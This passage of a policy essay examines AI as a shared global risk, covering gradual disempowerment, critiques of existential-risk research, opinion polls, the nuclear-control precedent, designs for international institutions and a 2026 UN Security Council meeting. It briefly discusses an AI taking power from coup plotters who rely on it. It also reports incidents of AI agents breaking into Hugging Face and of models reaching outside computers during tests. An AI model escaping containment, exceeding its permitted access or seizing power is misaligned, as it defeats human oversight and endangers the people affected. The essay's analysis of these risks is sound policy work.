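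A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. A government that keeps people in charge of its army or economic planning fears falling behind its rivals. The economy, culture and the state then change together, because a company that has replaced its workers with AI has more money to spend on lobbying and on shaping opinion. Each step may look sensible to the person taking it, and every AI system may do what its user asked.

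In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence. They still vote and politicians still sign the laws, but AI systems draft and explain them. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy looks prosperous by standard economic measures. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

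Owning capital would not reliably protect people. Financial markets might move too fast for owners to follow, and the systems that manage their wealth might in effect own themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because many of the aristocrats' descendants remained very comfortable, and the aristocrats lost power to other humans rather than to AI systems.

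People who use AI to stage a coup may be in more immediate danger. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. If its goals differed from theirs, it could take power for itself, so they may be risking the same loss of control that everyone else fears.

| Outcome | Who gains | Who loses | Would preventing it appeal to everyone? |
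|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | Everyone | Yes, if they agree about the danger and the cost |
| Seizure of power | The group that takes over, if it can control its AI | Everyone else | No, once somebody expects to win |
| Gradual disempowerment | Early adopters, for a time | Perhaps everyone | Yes in the long run, but not to early adopters who care mostly about the near future |

Gradual disempowerment is the closest of the three to the fishery. Each company or country benefits from handing a little more control to AI, and together they may reach a result that none of them wanted. A country that refused alone could protect its citizens' influence for a while, but the strongest economies might then be in the countries whose people had given up the most influence.

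The argument is still mostly theoretical. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of American GDP, which should fall if machines are replacing people, had stayed around 60% for over a century. They also don't fully explain why owners with honest and capable AI advisers wouldn't notice the problem and agree to stop. They answer that noticing might not be enough, since anyone who stopped would lose out.

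### Who is "humanity"?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives. Its "goals" emerge from billions of people and countless institutions. When somebody says humanity must do something about AI, a particular group has decided what should be done.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to who has been in that group. They argue that research on existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope of improving humans through technology with the view that we should maximise total happiness and give enormous weight to the far future. On Nick Bostrom's early definition, they write, a world in which people lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Few people would put that in the same category as extinction.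 Cremer and Kemp think that researchers in the field speak for all of humanity while reflecting the values of a powerful minority, and that their approach suits elites who are themselves adding to the risk. They would study how people might die out separately from theories about what an ideal future contains, and they would let the public take part in judging risks.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a harsher criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They connect the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that companies use the promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity to justify projects that harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They think engineers should instead build systems with a limited, well-defined purpose.

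An idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. A system capable of killing everyone would be just as capable whatever its critics' philosophy and whoever funded their research. Gebru and Torres have a stronger point about the companies, because a firm that says it is saving humanity can use that flattering claim to justify its continued growth.

Others accept that the researchers are sincere and object to the effect of what they say. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in a 2023 essay for Noema, argue that attention is limited and that talk of extinction draws it away from surveillance, manipulation, lost jobs and the concentration of wealth. They think that work on present harms also reduces the long-term danger, while work aimed at superintelligence does less for present problems. They also consider extinction very unlikely, partly because AI needs people to mine its metals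 and build its power stations. That is a fair description of the present, but the argument about disempowerment starts from the day when AI no longer needs them. (One of the four writers was a vice president at Google, so suspicion about interests can point in more than one direction.)

In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of catastrophic AI risks distracts people from present harms. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or potential benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but a parliament with time for only one AI bill could still behave differently.

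The simplest reply to the critics is that human extinction would kill poor people too, though they would have had less say in causing it. People who care about equality therefore have reason to want more control over the companies that create the danger.

Many rules would serve both sets of concerns. Outside inspectors can check for dangerous abilities and discrimination in the same visit, and liability for harm caused by carelessness applies to a wrongful arrest as well as a pandemic. Richards and colleagues agree that everyone should want to keep autonomous AI from commanding nuclear weapons.

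In other cases the two concerns require opposite policies. Restricting the release of models that anyone can download and modify may keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, but it also helps a few companies preserve their monopoly. Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams merge to reduce racing, while Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical protection against oligarchy. People who agree that both dangers threaten humanity can still disagree about policy, because those who fear extinction most will usually prefer fewer developers, while those who most fear the developers' owners will prefer more.

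### Do people see the danger as shared?

Many people worry that AI will cause human extinction. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and 40% were not very or not at all concerned. The share who were concerned was 43% in mid-2025, so the worry has lasted. Its strength is less clear, because people can say they are somewhat concerned without giving anything up.

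The large international surveys ask about AI more generally. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The 2019 World Risk Poll asked more than 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Almost half of those in North and Latin America expected harm, compared with about a tenth of those in East Asia.

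Trust in AI also varies with income and education. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, found that about three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones. But people with degrees and higher incomes tended to trust it more. The most trusting people were often those already doing well in their own country and those in countries that hope to catch up. This looks more like a difference in what people expect to gain than in how exposed they are to a catastrophe.

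The divide is widest between the public and the people who work on AI. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and 15% of the experts expected it to harm them, compared with 43% of the public. The experts know more about AI, but they also have better-paid jobs in the industry, and the poll doesn't show which explains their optimism.

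People also distinguish between how AI will affect others and how it will affect them. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew report in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within 20 years, but only 28% expected one on their own job. He interprets this gap as wishful thinking, but both answers could be right if AI transformed about a quarter of all jobs.

None of these polls included a question about whether a catastrophe would hit rich and poor alike. The questions about daily life and trust don't distinguish people who fear extinction from people who fear losing their jobs, and these groups may want very different laws. The polls suggest that worry about AI is widespread, but that people in different countries and classes disagree about whether the technology will be good for them.

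## How shared risk has been used to argue for international institutions

People who disagree about whether AI will be good for them can still agree that they don't want it to kill them. Scientists, company leaders and governments have based a case for international institutions on that agreement. The full argument has four steps:

1. The harm would cross borders.
2. No state can prevent it alone.
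3. Each state, acting in its own interest, will do too little to prevent it.
4. Therefore the world needs international rules or institutions.

Shared exposure to a risk shows that the harm would cross borders, but not whether one state could prevent it alone. That depends on how countries' separate efforts combine. One country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, but short of threats or force it cannot stop a foreign company from releasing a dangerous AI system. The argument for an international institution also assumes an incentive gap, meaning that states will do too little to prevent the harm. It further assumes, though people seldom say so, that an institution could get states to do more without causing worse problems than it solved.

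There is a gap between the early steps of the argument and the later ones. A state that would lose everything in a catastrophe has a strong reason to prevent it, and in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments, people free-rode least on weakest-link goods. So someone who shows that AI could kill everyone, and that no country can prevent this alone, still has to explain why governments wouldn't try hard enough. The usual explanation is rivalry, which people first developed to explain the risk from nuclear weapons.

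### The nuclear precedent

In June 1945, before the bombing of Hiroshima, scientists working on the atomic bomb in Chicago warned the American government of a coming arms race. Arms Control Wonk's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* quotes their belief that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent an effective treaty, a situation game theorists call an assurance game.

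Nine months later, the whole argument was set out by a panel of advisers to the American government, made up of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the head of a public electricity agency and three company executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, started from the agreement between the United States, Britain and Canada that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them.

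Barnard and colleagues unanimously rejected an arrangement that many people at the time hoped for, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. Much of the work of producing atomic energy is the same whether a country wants electricity or a bomb, so its neighbours would have to rely on its good faith. The fear that a neighbour was cheating would itself be a strong reason to cheat. They called national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty".

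They also expected inspection to fail in practice. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The inspectors would need to understand the technology as well as the people they were checking, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Few people with that ability would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith.

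The panel therefore proposed that an international authority own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and do the dangerous work in place of governments, while countries and companies remained free to do the rest. If a country then opened its own uranium mine, that alone would be a warning, without anyone having to prove what the mine was for. The Soviet Union blocked a version of this plan at the United Nations.

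The plan also depended on uranium. Nobody could make a bomb or a reactor without it, so the authority would know what to control. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which very few factories can make. But the same chips run weather forecasts and translation software, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result.

In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists made a simpler appeal. "All, equally, are in peril," they wrote, and hoped that people who understood the danger would avert it together. On this view, the main obstacle is ignorance. The signatories thought the word "mankind" was too vague to make people realise that they and their grandchildren might die.

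The Russell–Einstein Manifesto also argued that a treaty banning hydrogen bombs would not survive the outbreak of war, even if both sides understood the danger, because a side that made the bombs would defeat a side that kept its promise. It concluded that countries had to give up war itself, which would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". But it proposed no institution to impose such limits. It asked governments only to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully.

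Their hope was partly justified. No two countries have fought a nuclear war, and fear of the result is probably one reason. But the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands more warheads. The shared danger seems to have discouraged governments from using the weapons much more than from making them. This precedent is worrying for AI, because building a system that nobody can control may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

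### From nuclear weapons to AI

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, explains why states might do too little even without a rival. Reducing the risk of extinction is a global public good, so even a large nation that pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit. Most of the benefit goes to future generations, who cannot pay towards it. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), which Bostrom directed at Oxford, similarly wrote that "individual nations will tend to underinvest".

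A country that receives only a small share of an enormous benefit may still gain enough to pay for it alone. In an earlier example, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point was worth $34 trillion to Americans, who are only about 4% of the world's people. If a precaution achieved this for $100 billion, the United States would have reason to pay for all of it. So even if safety is a public good, states won't necessarily do too little to provide it. They will if safety is very expensive, or if a state that pays for it falls behind its rivals. They may also do too little because they don't believe in the danger, which is a different problem from collective action.

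Bostrom's point about future generations also weakens the case for relying on international institutions. He notes that even a world state might receive only a small fraction of the benefits of preventing extinction. A treaty among today's governments could make each consider foreigners' interests, but people not yet born would still have no representation.

The argument reached a much wider audience in 2023. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers released their systems. The proposal also suggested that governments might merge the leading projects into one, or that everyone might agree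 to a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability. Smaller projects would be exempt.

The three founders argue almost directly from the possibility of existential risk to the need for the institution, without explaining why companies or states would be too careless if left alone. They also reject stopping development altogether, partly because it would need "something like a global surveillance regime". But an inspectorate would have the same trouble finding hidden projects. The best defence of their position is that companies have less reason to hide from inspectors who are likely to let them continue.

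Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others had signed a one-sentence statement that the danger of AI wiping out humanity should be treated as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention incentives or institutions, so Matthew Barnett, who thinks companies already have good reason to be careful, could accept it and still oppose an international agency.

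Twenty-eight countries and the European Union issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* in November 2023. They wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed through international cooperation", but they drew this conclusion without addressing countries' incentives. The governments promised to cooperate through existing forums and to support a network of safety research, while each made policies suited to its own circumstances. These commitments might be enough if the governments already had good incentives to cooperate, but not if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

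Scientists from China and Western countries have made a fuller case at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The first was held in England in October 2023, and a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed "red lines" that AI development should not cross. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that participants in Venice that September, including Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, discussed how to enforce these lines. Noema introduces the Venice meeting with the Russell–Einstein manifesto, in which scientists also spoke across a political divide.

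The Venice participants went further than Russell and Einstein in saying what governments should do. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to prepare for emergencies, adopt a framework for assuring that AI systems are safe, and support independent research on verification. The verification research matters most for the incentive gap, because both sides would have less reason to assume the worst if they could check each other's claims. But describing safety as a public good does not show whether states lack trust or would break an agreement even if they trusted each other. IDAIS, which organises the meetings, held another in Shanghai in July 2025, where scientists again called for international cooperation.

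The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban that would be lifted only with "strong public buy-in", among other conditions. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives a wide range of reasons, from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction. Many of these harms would not fall on everyone, so the statement relies less on shared risk than the 2023 statement did. Requiring public support would give a say to people who might lose from AI even if it works as intended.

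The signatories do not specify who would impose the ban or whose public would have to agree. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a "global ban", but the 30-word statement is too short to establish whether that means a treaty or similar laws that countries pass separately.

| Text | Harm crosses borders | No state can prevent it alone | States will do too little | What institutions could do |
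|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnard and colleagues, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of rivalry | Argued in detail |
| Russell–Einstein manifesto, 1955 | Yes | Yes | Partly, through ignorance and wartime pressure | Left out |
| Bostrom, 2012 | Yes | For some risks | Yes | Discussed, with warnings |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Implied | Implied | Left out | Specific proposal |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Yes | Left out | Left out | Left out |
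| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Implied | Left out | Existing forums only |
| Venice statement, 2024 | Yes | Implied | Implied by "public good" | Specific proposals |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | For some harms | Left out | Left out | A ban, with no enforcer |

The shorter public texts about AI usually leave out the claim about incentives, though the AI employees' letter of July 2026 names the competitive pressure not to slow down. A government may not want to sign a statement that it will be careless if left alone, and a short text attracts more signatures if it avoids contentious points. The omission matters because the right institution depends on why states do too little about the risk. If they lack information, they can share research. If they lack trust, they need inspections, and if they would cheat even on a partner they trusted, they also need penalties.

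### Different goods, different institutions

The literature review *Advanced AI governance* lists pauses, licensing systems, research hubs and several kinds of international agreement among existing proposals. Four models cover most of the international ones:

| Institution | What it is best at | Who has to take part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Finding careless developers | Every state with a frontier developer, and preferably the chip makers | The strongest states have to let it in |
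| Joint laboratory | Safety research | One rich state could be enough | Developers may ignore its results |
| Moratorium treaty | Mutual restraint | Every state able to break it | A single secret project could defeat it |
| Club of states with frontier developers | Reaching a first agreement quickly | Two or three states | Most people who share the danger have no say |

Preventing the release of an uncontrollable AI system is close to a weakest-link good, because one developer's failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But an inspectorate can be useful without covering every developer. If eleven developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be 69%. Inspectors who made ten of them safe would reduce it to 10%. They would achieve much less against a terrorist, who could use the eleventh developer's system.

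An AI developer may be careless because it doesn't know how to be careful or because it doesn't want to be. Leading companies could help those who don't know how by sharing their safety tests and monitoring software. Rich countries similarly helped pay to eradicate smallpox in poorer ones, and benefited because the disease could no longer spread back to them. Sharing tools would do little for a company that skips tests because it is in a hurry. Such a company needs inspectors who can stop a release, or whose findings a government is willing to act on.

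The IAEA is a weaker model for an AI agency than OpenAI's proposal suggests. It mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspection. An AI agency would instead have to start with the countries that are furthest ahead in AI. Quartz also notes that North Korea left the IAEA and expelled its inspectors, and that budget cuts have made it hard for the agency to keep up.

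Safety research is partly a best-shot good, because if one laboratory found and published a reliable way to control very capable systems, everyone could use it. The usual model for a joint effort is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) describes how a similar laboratory for AI could pool more computing power than most countries can afford alone, attract researchers away from private companies, and protect their work from national politics.

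Trust and access are stronger reasons for a joint laboratory than funding, for which it may not be needed. Suppose the research cost $50 billion and lowered the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point. On the earlier figures, that reduction would be worth $340 billion to Americans, so the United States could sensibly pay for the research alone. But a Chinese developer may hesitate to rely on a safety method that only Americans have tested, and an American laboratory may keep its best results secret if they also help to build stronger systems.

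Safety research is also not purely a best-shot good. Different designs may need different solutions, so several teams can each contribute. And even the best method won't protect people if a careless company doesn't use it. That makes safety a weakest-link problem again, which research alone cannot solve.

Incident reporting works more like a summation good, because each participant adds to what the others can learn. Suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance in a given year of noticing a rare and dangerous kind of failure. The chance that at least one notices is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. A system with five members is therefore worth having, and it can start before everyone else joins.

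The obstacle to incident reporting is that a company that reports faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its competitors learn from the incident. The Center for Data Innovation's *Enhancing International Collaboration To Improve Open-Source AI Safety and Security* (2024) recommends common reporting rules across countries and suggests rewarding companies that report. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A scheme that protects AI companies this way would probably have to exclude serious harm to outsiders, or companies could use it to escape responsibility for incidents like the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal.

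A moratorium is the clearest case of mutual restraint. It might be easier to verify than a limit on the pace of progress, because inspectors would only have to check whether anyone was building systems above the permitted level. That would require little surveillance as long as building them takes enormous data centres. It would require much more if the cost kept falling, and OpenAI's warning is serious on this point.

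States could also write the treaty so that it binds nobody until every country with a frontier developer has joined. No country would then risk stopping alone, which would solve the problem if the states were in an assurance game. But any one of these countries could block the treaty by staying out. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests similarly requires 44 named countries to ratify it before it takes effect. The United States and China are among those that have signed without ratifying, and the treaty has never taken effect.

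### Does everyone have to join?

Very few countries have companies that can build the most capable AI, so a universal organisation may be unnecessary. Restraint by most countries would make no difference, just as emissions cuts by Monaco would make no difference to the climate. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion in the United States and $97 billion in China, compared with $46 billion in France and Germany combined. The paper argues that agreement on limits for military AI has to begin with the United States and China, because no broader consensus is possible without them.

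Members of a small club can also watch each other more closely and, as with pollution treaties, make more credible threats against cheats. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that some cooperation may be feasible only in small groups with the relevant technology, and that such groups can act faster than universal bodies.

But the club would probably have to grow. An inspectorate that tracked chips would need cooperation from Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and from the Netherlands, which makes the machines that produce them. A company could also move its data centres to a country outside the agreement. The number of countries able to build dangerous systems may rise too, and Kerry and colleagues point to China's success in building on open models as something that could change which countries can do so.

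Even if a club could prevent the catastrophe, its members would have no reason to prevent it as thoroughly as the rest of the world would like. Suppose a precaution is worth $100 billion to the world and everybody benefits equally. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so acting alone it would pay up to about $4 billion. The United States and China together have 22%, so they would pay up to $22 billion. They would still refuse the precaution if it cost them $50 billion, half of what it is worth to the world. Other countries could pay part of the bill, and might reasonably want a say in return.

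Common exposure most strongly supports the claim that people in countries such as Kenya and Chile should be heard about a risk that others impose on them. It doesn't show that their governments must sign an agreement before it can work. One arrangement would be for the states with frontier developers to accept binding limits first, while a wider body received the inspectors' reports and could call for stricter limits. The wider body would have little power, but its members would be kept informed.

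### The power of a central body

Any institution strong enough to restrain the leading AI companies could also be dangerous. Bostrom writes in his notes that preventing some future catastrophes might require states to monitor every significant group or individual, and he warns that coordination strong enough to do this could end in permanent totalitarian rule. People who fear concentration of power more than extinction may therefore prefer no central body.

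The worry applies more to some of the four models than to others. A joint laboratory that built the world's most capable system would be the most tempting to seize, and the country that hosted its computers would be best placed to seize it. Barnard and colleagues faced a similar problem with atomic plants. They required that a country such as the United States still be relatively secure compared with any other if international control collapsed. A single AI laboratory in one country would fail that test for everyone except the host. Inspectors have much less power because they know about the dangerous systems but don't run them, though they could still leak secrets or favour one company.

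Kerry and colleagues would rely on many overlapping organisations instead of a central body, much as the internet runs without a single authority. If one fails, others can continue, and governments can learn from several experiments at once. This is sensible for research and incident reporting, because duplicating work costs a little money and may produce new findings.

Having several institutions works much less well for restraint than for research. If five organisations set different limits on dangerous systems, a careless developer will look for the weakest limits. The Carnegie Endowment supports a system of several institutions but concedes that it can leave gaps and let dissatisfied countries look for a more convenient forum. Restraint therefore needs common rules more than research does, though one organisation doesn't necessarily have to do everything.

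Without a central body, power would not stay dispersed either. Krasodomski and colleagues worry that a few companies already dominate the technology and could shape the rules meant to restrain them. The choice is then partly between power that companies hold now and power that an international body might abuse later. The Acheson–Lilienthal report said that making the authority it proposed accountable to the United Nations and to individual countries would take "extraordinary care and ingenuity". An AI agency could limit its own reach by inspecting only the largest projects, as OpenAI proposed, and by leaving research to a separate laboratory, so that nobody judging a system's safety would also own it.

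## How governments have answered the argument

An international AI agency could achieve little without the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. On 23 September 2026, both governments heard the case for common rules at the United Nations Security Council. The American government rejected new global rules, while the Chinese government welcomed cooperation but warned against letting a small group run it.

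### The Security Council meeting

Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that the Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, convened by France, which held the presidency that month. The Council had debated AI several times since 2023. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its own models reached outside computers during tests.

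Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity, and that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better ways to verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Sam Altman also wanted common standards and fast reporting. He reminded the ambassadors that countries that compete and dislike each other have sometimes cooperated over a powerful new technology (The Times of Israel, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*).

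Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, described a threat from AI that crosses borders, that no member of the Council would choose, and that none could contain alone. He wanted governments to license the most capable systems.

The speakers covered the first two steps of the argument for international institutions, that the harm would cross borders and that no state can prevent it alone. They said less about why governments would do too little. Amodei and Altman mostly asked for testing and reporting, which would leave each country free to develop AI as fast as it liked. The Council could hardly have imposed more, because the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

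### One premise, two policies

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted governments to build expertise at home and share best practices, arguing that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that America was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

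Kratsios has a reasonable case against detailed rules, which could be wrong or soon out of date. But a government that doesn't understand a technology also has reason to be careful with it, and the testing and reporting Amodei requested would help governments learn.

The other American objection is about China. Two weeks before the Council met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). The warning shows how high the stakes of losing look from Washington, but it can't be literally true if AI might cause human extinction, which would matter to Americans at least as much as a Chinese victory.

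People who accept that everyone is exposed to an AI catastrophe can still reach opposite conclusions about policy. Some conclude that the rules have to bind every developer, and others that no country can safely stop developing AI, because its rivals won't. They disagree about what the rival would do and how bad its victory would be.

A government would reject even a treaty that stops both sides only if it thought the rival would cheat without getting caught, or if it thought it was winning and preferred winning to a tie. Trump's remarks about the American lead suggest the second reason. A leader who prefers the race to a mutual halt is in a distributive conflict with everyone who would share the danger but not the benefits of winning, rather than in a prisoner's dilemma.

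He may also think the danger is small. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November, he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching. Someone who believes that has little reason to want a treaty, whatever China does.

### Could the companies simply stop?

Bengio told the Council that the companies can slow down, rejecting their claim that a race prevents them from doing so. He called the race "the product of choices" that the companies make, not "a law of nature."

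Altman partly agreed with him. He denied that OpenAI was in a race that stopped it from slowing down, and said the company had slowed down unilaterally before and would again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, but said the risks were bigger than any one company. Both companies had called for a slower pace earlier that month and had released new models within the previous week.

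The best reply to Bengio is that every collective action problem results from choices. Nobody forces a fishing crew to take another tonne of fish. The important question is how much would change if one crew stayed in port. If OpenAI stopped, it would remove its own share of the danger, but its customers, investors and engineers could move to a company that carried on. The leading American companies could end their part of the race by agreeing to slow down together, but an agreement among competitors to hold back products could break American antitrust law and would not bind Chinese companies.

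This reply is only a partial excuse. A company that cannot end the race can still choose not to lead it, or not to release its most dangerous system. The American government doesn't have the companies' problem, because it could slow all of them at once. If Trump is right that the United States is far ahead, the government could do this for some time without the country losing its lead.

He may be wrong about the lead. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. But he said the company chose that model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, so his example is weak evidence of which country's AI is more capable.

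Bengio is right that the companies are responsible for what they do. If he meant that any one of them could make the world much safer by stopping, he was probably too optimistic.

### China, France and Britain

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for better regulation, preparation for emergencies and more international cooperation. He also warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique", accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

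This position suits China's interests. American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, so Beijing has good reason to object to technology blocs. Open models have won Chinese companies many users abroad, but they also make limits on AI harder to enforce, because nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous model once it has been published. China's domestic rules are stricter than America's in some ways, and include controls on algorithms and training data. But a government can regulate AI heavily to keep political control and still want to develop it quickly.

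Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said that the international community must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. The precedent is less encouraging than he made it sound, because the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy failed and the later inspection system left the nuclear powers with their weapons.

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for a treaty, and the Act's duties for developers of the most capable general models began to apply in August 2025. European countries can therefore regulate AI while others don't, as several of them did with carbon taxes. But Europe has less to lose from regulating than the United States does, because few of the companies that would have to slow down are European.

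Britain went furthest in accepting the companies' warnings. "We cannot ignore them. Because they are right," Ed Miliband said in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He proposed rigorous testing of frontier models, an assurance system to establish trust in them, and enough access for governments to see what the companies are doing. He also wanted stronger cyber defences and better protection for infrastructure and banks. These last measures are private protection, which Britain can buy whether or not anyone else cooperates.

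Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" because it has close ties with the United States and decent relations with China, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. He hopes to agree a single set of global principles and standards while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

He explained what they might contain on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

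- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement, which he called a dangerous tipping point. None of the four guardrails would directly forbid developers from building such a system, though the first comes closest if it means that nobody may build a system before showing how to control it. It is also unclear where the British line in the sand lies, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments people cooperated badly when they did not know where the danger began.

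The core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI. Xi Jinping has said nearly the same thing, and Bessent has spoken of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Governments can easily agree on this because none wants to lose control of its own technology, but it is harder to decide who has to give something up to ensure that humans keep control.

### States without frontier developers

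At the Council in September 2026, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitating today could lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe". Liberia has almost no AI development of its own to restrain, so he was in effect asking other governments to act.

Poorer countries often worry as much about missing AI's benefits as about its risks. In an earlier Council debate, in September 2025, President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia warned of "digital colonialism" and called for partnerships so that AI would help everyone advance. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* also quotes Algeria's foreign minister, who said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the regulations they needed. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked the Council to ensure that no military used AI without human oversight, which would mostly restrict countries with advanced armed forces.

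These demands can conflict, because limits on the leaders may also delay the benefits. The United States and China both appeal to countries that want access. Kratsios told allies and partners that they would share in the benefits of American AI, while Fu offered open models and the freedom to choose. A government that depends on either country's technology may be reluctant to criticise that country.

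The General Assembly has given these states more of a voice than the Security Council can. In August 2025 it created an independent scientific panel and a forum where all members can discuss AI governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can assess evidence and write reports but cannot slow down an American company, so fear of losing to China hardly explains the American vote. The US government seems to object to any UN role in governing AI, even an advisory one.

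Concern about extinction brought governments together at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, but many of those that joined later summits had other priorities, and attention has moved away from catastrophe. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. India's AI Impact Summit a year later focused much more on development and access. The summits in Britain, South Korea and France produced only non-binding pledges.

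### The American–Chinese dialogue

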